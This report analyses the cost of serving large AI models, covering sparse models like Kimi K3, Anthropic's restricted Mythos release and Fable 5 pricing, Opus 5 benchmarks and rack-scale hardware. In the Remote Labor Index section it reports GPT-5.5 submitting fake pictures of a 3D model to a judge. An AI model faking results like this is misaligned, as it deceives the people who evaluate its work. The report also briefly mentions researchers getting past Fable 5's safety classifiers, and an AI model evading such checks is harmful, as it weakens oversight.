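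Moonshot charges much more than DeepSeek, and the difference in active parameters doesn't fully explain the gap. K3 has about twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, but its output costs nearly four times what V4-Pro's did even at peak hours. A shortage of chips may be part of the reason. On July 19, 2026, soon after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity, according to a headline on the Chinese news site Yicai (2026).

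### What the unused parameters are worth

A sparse model is generally weaker than a dense one with the same total number of parameters, because each token passes through only a small part of it. A rough rule among practitioners compares a sparse model to a dense one whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameters:

equivalent dense size ≈ √(total × active)

For K3 this gives about 540 billion. By that rule, K3 needs about a fifth of the arithmetic and five times the memory of an equally good dense model. The rule has little theory behind it and is at best a rough guide for a model as sparse as K3. It does illustrate how each doubling of total parameters doubles the memory but adds less quality than the last. One source of waste is that experts can learn much the same thing. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* mentions DeepSeek's designs among those intended to reduce this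 overlap.

Labs evidently consider the trade worthwhile. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models Moonshot AI tested. The closed labs probably build sparse models too. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all use wide expert parallelism in production, which has no purpose in a dense model.

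### Sparse models and derivatives

Sparse models and derivatives can both be cheap to run, but sparsity is a design choice, while a derivative is a model that a larger one helped to train. Llama 4 Maverick is both, because it is sparse and was trained with help from Behemoth. K3 is sparse, but Moonshot calls it its most capable model so far, so it was not a cheap substitute for a better one. DeepSeek has not disclosed a teacher for V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model, and credits its gains to new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning.

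Sparsity gives a lab a way to cut its serving costs other than keeping its best model as a sealed teacher and selling only derivatives. If the best model used all of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the arithmetic alone would cost 27 times as much as K3's, and selling only derivatives would look attractive. With K3's design, the lab can sell the large model itself. Some cost pressure remains, because a lab can also make its small models sparse, which keeps them cheaper than the large one, and it may spend the savings on a bigger model. K3 has almost three times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V3.

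Sparsity does not protect the weights from theft, because every working copy must include all the experts. Each token uses only a few, but the next token may need any of the others. In DeepSeek's system, a thief who read the memory of one chip would have got less than 1% of the experts, but one who controlled a whole group of servers would have got the complete model. The size of those groups implies that DeepSeek was running about 30 complete copies of V3 and R1 on an average day. Spreading the experts across many servers kept that number down. If DeepSeek had put a copy on every two servers, it would have had more than 110.

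DeepSeek and Moonshot release their weights publicly, so theft is not a concern for them. For a lab that keeps its weights secret, the 4-bit format that helps make K3 practical to serve would also make a model easier to steal, because there is less data to copy. K3's weights would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but the 4-bit version takes up only 1.56 terabytes.

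## Claude Mythos, a costly model first withheld and then sold

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the closest thing to a test of whether serving costs keep a lab's best model off the market. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations, and two months later it sold a model of similar ability to anyone who would pay. Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model, so it was closer to a sealed teacher than GPT-4.5 was. The test is imperfect because the safeguards, price, chip supply and competition all changed during those two months.

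### From the leak to general sale

The public learned of Mythos by accident, through a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. Nolan (2026) reported the leak on March 26, 2026, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, and wrote that the draft described a new tier of model, larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus models. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statements that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that the company was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Stephanie Palazzolo, in The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*, adds that Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model", nearly the same phrase OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5.

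Anthropic told Fortune that these were early drafts. They are still useful evidence because Anthropic wrote them before anyone had accused it of restricting Mythos to save chips. But a company about to charge a high price has some reason to stress its costs.

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The company offered access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but the company promised participants up to $100 million in free usage.

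On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers check the requests it receives. They redirect those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and apparent attempts to distil Fable 5 into a rival's model, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations it had vetted. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

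Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested the method and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fortune (2026) confirmed this with a post by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

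| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | About 50 organisations |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Anyone; free to subscribers until June 22 |
| June 12 | Fable 5, suspended | – | Nobody |
| July 1 | Fable 5, restored | $10 / $50 | Anyone; subscribers could spend half their weekly allowance on it until July 7, then paid extra |
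| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Anyone |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Anyone |

The July terms come from Anthropic's redeployment post, and the September price comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest price.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because the model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It had already given this reason in the leaked draft, alongside the remarks about cost. Anthropic planned to let the people who defend software use the model first, so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

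At an event on May 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an earlier model had found about 20 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and Mythos had found almost 300 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). Mythos had also found tens of thousands in other software, and developers had fixed only a small fraction of them. Amodei guessed that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind, and said that was roughly how long developers had to fix the vulnerabilities.

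In an April statement quoted by WaveSpeed, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that its "eventual goal" was to let users deploy models of that class at scale. It made the wider release conditional on new safeguards.

### The sceptics' explanation

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, supported giving Mythos to defenders first but thought Anthropic had other reasons to limit it. In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, he argued that a lab will keep its chips busy whatever it sells, so the real cost of serving one model is the other work those chips could have done. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models, and offering Mythos to flat-fee subscribers would have made the shortage of computing power much worse.

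Thompson also pointed to distillation. If competitors trained cheaper models on Mythos's answers, Anthropic would find it harder to charge high prices. A restricted release would protect those prices for a while.

The shortage was real. In April, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) described repeated outages and new usage limits at peak hours. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. In a May newsletter, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) relayed Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at an eightyfold rate.

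OpenAI promoted the same theory, which served its interests as a competitor. *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a memo in which OpenAI said its larger supply of chips gave it an advantage over Anthropic. A fuller copy of the story in The Edge Singapore shows that the memo cited Thompson on the reasons for restricting Mythos. By May 7, according to the Bloomberg column *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026), the suspicion had grown louder as outside analysts questioned whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic had suggested.

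Two of Anthropic's statements about chips could both be true, although they seem to conflict. In late April it told Nolan that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that a week later a spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint". The second statement answered a narrower question, about Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing. The White House objected to that plan, partly because officials doubted that the company had enough chips, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic could have had plenty of capacity for 120 organisations but far too little for millions of people.

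The preview was small. At $125 per million output tokens, the full $100 million in credits would have bought 800 billion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek generated in five days in early 2025. The credits equalled about a third of one percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $30 billion. Mythos must have used a small part of Anthropic's chips while so few organisations had access, but we can infer little from that about what a general release would have required.

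### Which predictions held

Anthropic kept restricting the dangerous abilities even after it could serve the model widely, as we would expect if security was the reason for withholding it. It sold Fable 5 to everyone but Mythos 5 only to vetted users. A shortage of chips can't explain the difference, because the two are the same model at the same price and presumably cost about the same to run. The division was still in place in November, when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams and life scientists for the same $8 and $40 as Fable 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

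Anthropic also moved staff from other teams in the month before the June launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. It would have had little reason to do this if it had only been waiting for chips. During the shortage, it also tried to more than double the number of Glasswing organisations, which suggests that it was not trying to keep usage as low as possible.

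A lab that is short of chips can raise a model's price instead of withholding it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, selling it to any developer at a very high price while the company was out of GPUs. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview the same way at $125 and raised the price if demand was too high. Instead, it gave much of the usage away as credits. The credits may have been partly marketing, since some recipients were among the world's largest companies, but they were a poor way to maximize revenue from scarce chips.

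The chip explanation fits the terms of the June release better. Anthropic wrote that it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Customers who paid by the token got full access immediately, while subscribers were to lose free access after two weeks and get it back only "when sufficient capacity allows". After the suspension, Anthropic capped subscribers' use at half their weekly allowance and soon began charging them extra.

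This pattern follows from Thompson's argument, and flat fees were the problem. A model that writes 50 tokens per second for eight hours produces 1.44 million tokens, which cost $72 at Fable 5's list price. Without a usage limit, a subscriber to Anthropic's $20-a-month Pro plan who left Fable 5 working overnight could have used tokens worth more than three months' fees. Anthropic was recommending the model for long projects of this kind.

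But the same terms are evidence against the idea that a chip shortage alone had kept Mythos off the market. If Anthropic had only been waiting for chips, it would have waited until it had enough capacity to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions, but it released the model before then.

The security explanation has weak points too. Amodei said in May that most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed, and five weeks later the public could use Fable 5. The release therefore relied more on the classifiers than on the flaws having been fixed. Outside testers had not found a universal method of defeating the safeguards, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

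Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it had commercial reasons to decide quickly. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and Lichtenberg notes that it did almost as well as Mythos when the UK government tested both on a complete cyberattack. Each week of delay lost sales to a rival and did less to keep such abilities from attackers. After the launch, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson sympathized with people who regard the company's warnings as marketing, given how soon the sale followed, but he was very impressed with Fable.

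Security better explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos, and scarce chips better explain how it sold the model afterwards. Both may have delayed the release. Anthropic had planned to make Mythos cheaper to run before selling it widely, and it also needed safeguards, so the release date would have depended on whichever took longer. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff, and its capacity was limited in June. These facts suggest that the safeguards took longer, but outsiders can't be sure.

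### What the falling price shows

The June price was 60% below the preview price, and the November price was another 20% lower. Over seven months, the price of output tokens fell by more than two-thirds, from $125 to $40 per million. The cost of serving the model may not have fallen by as much, because at least five causes could have lowered the price.

- **Better hardware.** Anthropic was expecting significant new capacity from Amazon and Google within months. Newer chips could have reduced the cost of running the same model.
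- **A changed model.** Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger and cost much less. It may have made the preview more efficient, or trained a different model that needed less computation.
- **Fuller batches.** A very sparse model may need thousands of simultaneous requests to run efficiently, as Kimi K3 does. About 50 organisations might not have supplied them, so the wider release could itself have lowered the cost per token.
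- **Lower margins.** Anthropic may have set the preview price high because few customers would pay it in full, then accepted a smaller profit on each token to reach a larger market.
- **Competition.** By November, customers could choose between Fable and newer models from OpenAI and Google. A lab may cut its price to keep customers even if its costs have not changed.

These causes are compatible, and Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell them apart. The price gives a rough ceiling on the cost of serving the model. If Anthropic was not selling at a loss, a million output tokens cost it less than $50 to generate in June and less than $40 in November. Customers can also buy a fast mode for Fable 5.2, which runs up to 2.5 times faster and costs $80 per million output tokens, well below the preview's price at ordinary speed.

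A model with a higher price per token can still cost less per task if it solves the problem in fewer attempts. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, argued in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Fable 5 could have a lower overall cost per task than cheaper models because it was more capable. Some customers would then choose the large model to save money. In the September update, Anthropic also kept its main prices the same but cut by 75% the charge for rereading text that the model had already processed, which matters a great deal for agents that repeatedly work through the same long record.

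Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale, which complicates the case because the model it sold, Fable 5, may be different. If Fable 5 is a smaller model that learned from the preview, customers got a derivative. Anthropic has not disclosed any such link, so Fable 5 is best described as a cheaper model of the same class. The distinction would matter little for theft, because by Anthropic's account the model it deployed was at least as capable as the one it had withheld. Someone who stole the deployed weights would therefore lose nothing by not having the original.

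### Rationing without withholding

Mythos was expensive to serve during the months Anthropic withheld it, but the cost did not keep a model of its class off the market. Anthropic could have kept selling only Opus, which was already a strong, cheaper product. Instead, it released the larger model once it judged the safeguards ready, and managed the cost through prices and usage limits.

The government's June suspension order relieved Anthropic of serving its most demanding model for nearly three weeks, at a time when the company was short of chips. Anthropic still protested, worked to have the order lifted, and accepted a classifier that would block a larger number of harmless requests. It had its reputation to protect as well as its revenue, but here too it clearly did not think it was better off without the model.

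Even during the April preview, approved customers could reach Mythos over the internet through Anthropic's API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The weights therefore had to remain on machines that served outside customers, so the model was not a sealed teacher. Sealing it would have ended this access too, and with it the defensive work that was Anthropic's stated purpose for the preview.

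## Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model close to the largest

A lab that stopped selling its best model could still sell its second best, so its loss would depend on how much customers valued the difference between them. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 allow a comparison. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, about six weeks after launching Fable 5, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half of Fable 5's price. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as close to Fable 5 in intelligence, and Anthropic made it the default for Max plan subscribers.

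### Nearly the same scores at half the price

Customers can choose how much a Claude model reasons about a task through a setting called effort. Higher effort uses more tokens and usually gives better results, so Anthropic plotted each model's scores against its cost per task at several settings.

| Test | Fable 5's best result | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 (coding jobs) | 70.5% at $17.32 per task | 70% at $8.23 per task |
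| Frontier-Bench v0.1 (hard software engineering) | 33.7% at about $28 per attempt | 43.3% at best; passed 33.7% at about $8.50 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | – | Passed Fable 5's best at just over a third of the cost |

The CursorBench figures come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Frontier-Bench figures come from a blog post, *Opus 5 Does Fable 5's Job for Half the Price* (2026). The half-point difference on CursorBench is small enough to be due to chance.

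Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on eight of the 13 benchmarks that Anthropic published. Even so, the company's technical report on the model, *System Card* (2026), states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall.

Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered some of its scores. When a classifier blocked a request during the Frontier-Bench runs, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic used this fallback for both models, but it expected the cybersecurity classifiers to be triggered about 85% less often for Opus 5. The test therefore compares the products customers could buy, and may understate what Fable 5 could do without its classifiers.

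Customers who chose Opus 5 also avoided some of Fable 5's drawbacks. DeepLearning.AI's article lists frequent refusals of harmless science questions, exclusion from most subscription plans and a rule that Anthropic keep customers' data for 30 days.

### Price per token and cost per task

A customer pays for a finished job, and the price per token is only part of that cost:

cost per task = the sum, over each kind of token, of (number of tokens × price per token)

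On CursorBench, Opus 5 cost a little under half as much as Fable 5, and nearly all of the saving came from its lower price per token. On Frontier-Bench, it matched Fable 5's best score for about 30% of the cost, which means it used about 40% fewer tokens if the two models used the different kinds of tokens in similar proportions. Business customers had complained about how many tokens Fable 5 used, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026).

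A job can also cost more even when the price per token is lower. In September, Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, which cost 20% less per input and output token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) put the total saving on typical work at 40%. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the saving held at the default effort setting, but that the new model cost more than the old one at maximum effort. With a 20% discount, a job costs more if the new model uses over 25% more tokens than the old one.

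The price also depends on the kind of token. Anthropic charges less when an agent, a model working through a long task in many steps, rereads text already stored in a cache. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, according to the company, these cache reads make up most of the cost of coding and agent work. It lists the following prices.

| Price per million tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
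|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $5 | $4 | $10 |
| Output | $25 | $20 | $50 |
| Writing to the cache | $6.25 | $5 | $12.50 |
| Reading from the cache | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.25 |

Suppose an agent rereads 20 million cached tokens, writes 200,000 to the cache and produces 100,000 tokens of output. The job costs $13.75 with Opus 5 and $12.50 with Fable 5.1, although Fable's input and output prices are twice as high. With Opus 5.5 it costs $7.

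The difference in cost can also be larger than the difference in list price. Fable 5.2, released in November, costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable cost an average of $26.54 per task and took 45 minutes on the tests in Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts Opus 5.5 at $5.98 per task, less than a quarter as much. Fable scored 65 and Opus 58. The two cost figures cover slightly different sets of tests, so the ratio is approximate.

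Customers can't avoid the premium by choosing a lower effort setting. In *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), LeMagIT judged Fable 5.2 worthwhile only at high effort.

### Where Opus 5 falls short

Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test measures how well a model can find flaws and turn them into working attacks with little human help. The two models found flaws about equally well, but Opus 5 was far behind at exploiting them. Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so a smaller model would not necessarily have this weakness.

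Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, compared with 61.7% for the larger Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. A thief who stole the cheaper model might therefore be able to do nearly as much harm as with the larger one. Mythos 5.2 regained the lead in November with 76.3%.

In biology, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still considered Mythos 5 stronger because Opus 5 had important limitations when carrying out long research projects on its own.

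Opus 5 is also worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts and more likely to invent them, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The System Card reports that Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall, and that it often stated answers confidently when it was unsure. Weak recall would be unsurprising in a smaller model, which has fewer parameters to store facts in, but Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 5 or Fable 5.

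Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic continued to recommend Fable 5 for the most complex, long-running tasks. Anthropic had an interest in continuing to sell its more expensive model, but results on freelance projects suggest that the largest model can have an advantage that most benchmarks understate.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a paid freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, the test has 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9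 hours.

The agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

Anthropic published these results when it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

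| Model | Release | Score | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 17.9% | 43 |

A customer who used Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.2 would get about half as many acceptable projects, a gap far too large to be chance. The eight-project difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be chance, but Opus 5.5, the cheaper model, at least roughly matched Fable 5.1, the most expensive model then on general sale.

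Fable 5.2's larger class cannot by itself explain its lead, because Fable 5.1 is in the same class and passed fewer than half as many projects. Anthropic must have changed something else in the ten weeks between the two, such as the training methods, and may be able to use the same improvement in the next Opus. The later model did better in both comparisons. Without results for a Fable and an Opus trained at the same time with the same methods, the advantage of the larger class could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the 20 points.

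The larger class also scored about twice as high in earlier results. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. Its tokens cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's, so it could still use about one and a half times as many, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

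### Why other benchmarks show a smaller gap

Opus 5.5 came much closer to Fable 5.2 on most of the other tests that Anthropic published in November.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 39.4% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 58.7% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 64.4% |
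| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| Office work (AA-Briefcase, marked by rubric) | 66.1% | 61.2% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 87.2% |

One reason is that a freelance project either passes or fails. Suppose a project has 20 parts and the client rejects it if any part is bad. A model that gets each part right 95.7% of the time, independently of the others, completes about 42% of such projects, while one that gets each part right 92.6% of the time completes about 21%. Scoring the parts separately would show a gap of only three points. On the office-work test, where partial success earns credit, the gap is five points.

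This explanation might suggest that AI models fail more often on projects that take people longer, since longer jobs would have more parts. 新智元 reports that this pattern, familiar from programming, did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. The result suggests that length is not the main cause of failure, although the hours a person needs may be a poor guide to how many ways an AI can fail.

The subject matter probably contributes too, since many of the projects involve three-dimensional or visual work. Fable 5.2 also had a large lead in controlling a simulated robot, and Anthropic describes it as its best model for designing objects. A business that wants software may therefore lose less by choosing Opus 5.5 than the Remote Labor Index suggests.

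Labs can also train a cheap model more easily on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming, than on freelance projects, which are much harder to check. AI judges tried by the Center for AI Safety overstated Opus 4.8's success by a factor of about 2.5. In another case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file. Without a reliable automatic judge, a lab would struggle to train any model on such work, and a larger model may then do better because it copes with unfamiliar tasks.

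Tests by Epoch AI likewise show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how well they do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's staff. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's combined benchmark index, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded the work. Neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

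The cheaper model may still be enough for most customers. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that most tasks do not need a model of Mythos's size, and Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and office work. Customers who want an AI to complete a large, varied project without help have the most to lose from using a smaller model, and they may be willing to pay much more than the average customer.

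### The undisclosed origin of Opus 5

Outside observers have inferred that Anthropic distilled Opus 5 from Mythos, but the launch post does not mention distillation. The System Card lists "synthetic data generated by other models" as part of the training data, along with text from the internet and public and private datasets. Its description of the data does not name those models or give the synthetic data's share of the total.

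There are good reasons to suspect that Mythos was one of them. Anthropic was testing Mythos by March 2026, four months before releasing Opus 5, and labs often use their strongest models to write training material. Anthropic also tries to stop competitors from distilling Fable 5, so it evidently considers the model's answers useful for training.

But the phrase in the System Card would also be true if the data had come from older Claude models. Opus 5 also beat Fable 5 by almost ten points on Frontier-Bench, and on ARC-AGI 3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, it scored three times as high as the next-best model. A model trained only to imitate Fable 5 would be unlikely to do so well. Even if Opus 5 was trained on data from Mythos, Anthropic probably improved it a good deal with other data or reinforcement learning.

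Opus 5 is best described as a cheaper model because its status as a derivative is unconfirmed. However it was trained, it shows that a lab's second model can satisfy much of the demand for its best one. It is much weaker evidence that a lab could produce such a model by distilling from a sealed teacher. If Mythos contributed little to Opus 5's training, a lab may be able to build a nearly equal product without a larger teacher, and would have less reason to train one for that purpose.

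## Rack-scale accelerators and the cost of very large models

GPT-4.5 may have been expensive to serve mainly because the eight-chip servers of its time were too small for it. NVIDIA, Amazon and Google now build systems that link 64 chips or more. If these systems make very large models cheap enough to serve, a lab will have much less reason to withhold its largest model.

### Why memory per system matters

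To generate text, the chips make repeated passes through all the model's layers, reading the weights and the KV cache once per pass. In a scale-up system, all the chips read their own shares at the same time. NVIDIA's GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads 8 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes 36 milliseconds. A system of 72 chips can therefore read nine times as much data in that time as a system of eight.

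An operator can run a model that is too large for one system on several in a row, an arrangement called a pipeline. Each system holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The systems exchange little data, so slow links between them do little harm, but every request has to wait for each system in turn. Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong user who estimated the size of GPT-4.5, worked out the delay for systems that use half their memory for weights and half for the cache. His reasoning leads to this formula:

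time per pass = R × (S + 1) ÷ 2

R is the time a chip takes to read its whole memory, and S is the number of systems in the pipeline. A request waits while all S systems read their weights, which takes S × R ÷ 2. Each system reads the cache only for the requests it is processing at that moment, so the cache adds R ÷ 2 across the whole pipeline.

Suppose an operator has 72 GB300-class chips and a model that fills half their memory. A pass takes 36 milliseconds if the chips are in a single rack and 180 milliseconds if they are in nine eight-chip servers. The chips hold the same number of conversations either way, so the servers generate tokens a fifth as fast and each token costs about five times as much.

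The operator could instead spread the model's experts over all nine servers, as DeepSeek does, but Nesov doubts that this method can serve much larger models at a good speed without raising the cost.

Nesov's figures for GPT-4.5 show how much the choice of servers could have affected its speed. He assumes that a model of its scale has about 7 trillion parameters and would have needed five servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. On those servers, a pass would take 68 milliseconds, which allows at most 44 tokens per second if each pass yields three tokens. A single rack of 72 GB200 chips could hold the model and complete a pass in 24 milliseconds, which allows up to 125 tokens per second.

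Faster memory also helps. A rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips has no more memory than a GB300 rack, but its chips can read all of their memory in 13 milliseconds. Four of these racks in a pipeline would take about 33 milliseconds per pass, slightly less than one GB300 rack takes.

### Systems on sale and systems promised

| System | Memory in the whole system | Time to read it once | Widely installed or expected |
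|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server (8 chips) | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2023 |
| H200 server (8 chips) | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 2024 |
| B200 server (8 chips) | 1.5 TB | 24 ms | 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra (64 chips) | 6 TB | 33 ms | 2025 |
| GB200 NVL72 (72 chips) | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2025 |
| GB300 NVL72 (72 chips) | 21 TB | 36 ms | 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (72 chips) | 21 TB | 13 ms | First shipped in 2026 |
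| Rubin Ultra in the current rack (72 chips) | about 28 TB | 13 ms | 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra in the Kyber rack (144 chips) | about 55 TB | 13 ms | Reportedly 2028 |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 295 TB | 33 ms | 2027 |

The figures for chips already on sale follow from their makers' specifications. The TPU 8i figures are Nesov's, and the Rubin Ultra figures follow from his estimate of 192 gigabytes of memory per compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic.

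NVIDIA announced on November 17, 2026 that the Vera Rubin rack had shipped. Data-centre operators brought it into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

Kyber's shipping date is less certain. NVIDIA showed the rack in March 2026, and Lockwood describes a design with 36 trays of four chips each. In July, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that NVIDIA would not ship it until 2028, more than a year late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) traces the delay to the circuit board that connects the compute trays to the switches. The board has 78 layers and covers nearly a square metre. Making the same connections with cables would take more than 20,000 of them.

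NVIDIA also dropped a stopgap that would have joined two current racks back to back. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese article by 龙 about the posts, reports that NVIDIA's largest customers objected to the odd design and the extra work of running it. In March, NVIDIA had presented still larger systems made of several racks, according to *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026). One of them links eight current racks with optical connections, and SemiAnalysis now expects it to arrive late or in small numbers.

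NVIDIA responded to the July report by saying "Our roadmap is intact" but gave no details. A week later Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan said a delay was unlikely to change NVIDIA's chip roadmap (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). In November NVIDIA again said its roadmap was on track, with Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028.

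None of these statements includes a date for the Kyber rack. NVIDIA can deliver the Rubin Ultra chip on time by putting it in the current rack, as SemiAnalysis expects, so both accounts could be true. For Kyber, 2028 is the safer assumption.

SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA has kept only a two-die version of Rubin Ultra, which would halve Nesov's figure of 110 terabytes of memory per Kyber rack to 55. NVIDIA had planned to put four compute dies and a terabyte of memory in each package, which would have given a rack about 147 terabytes. Nesov used 110 in expectation of shorter memory stacks.

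### The cost of a model with 10 trillion parameters

In 2026 Nesov estimated what it would cost to run a hypothetical sparse model on a GB300 rack. The model has 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and uses 1.3 trillion of them for each token. The cost of reading a prompt depends on arithmetic. Each chip can perform 5×10^15 operations per second, and Nesov assumes that it achieves 60% of that:

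operations per million input tokens = 2 × 1.3 trillion × 1 million = 2.6×10^18

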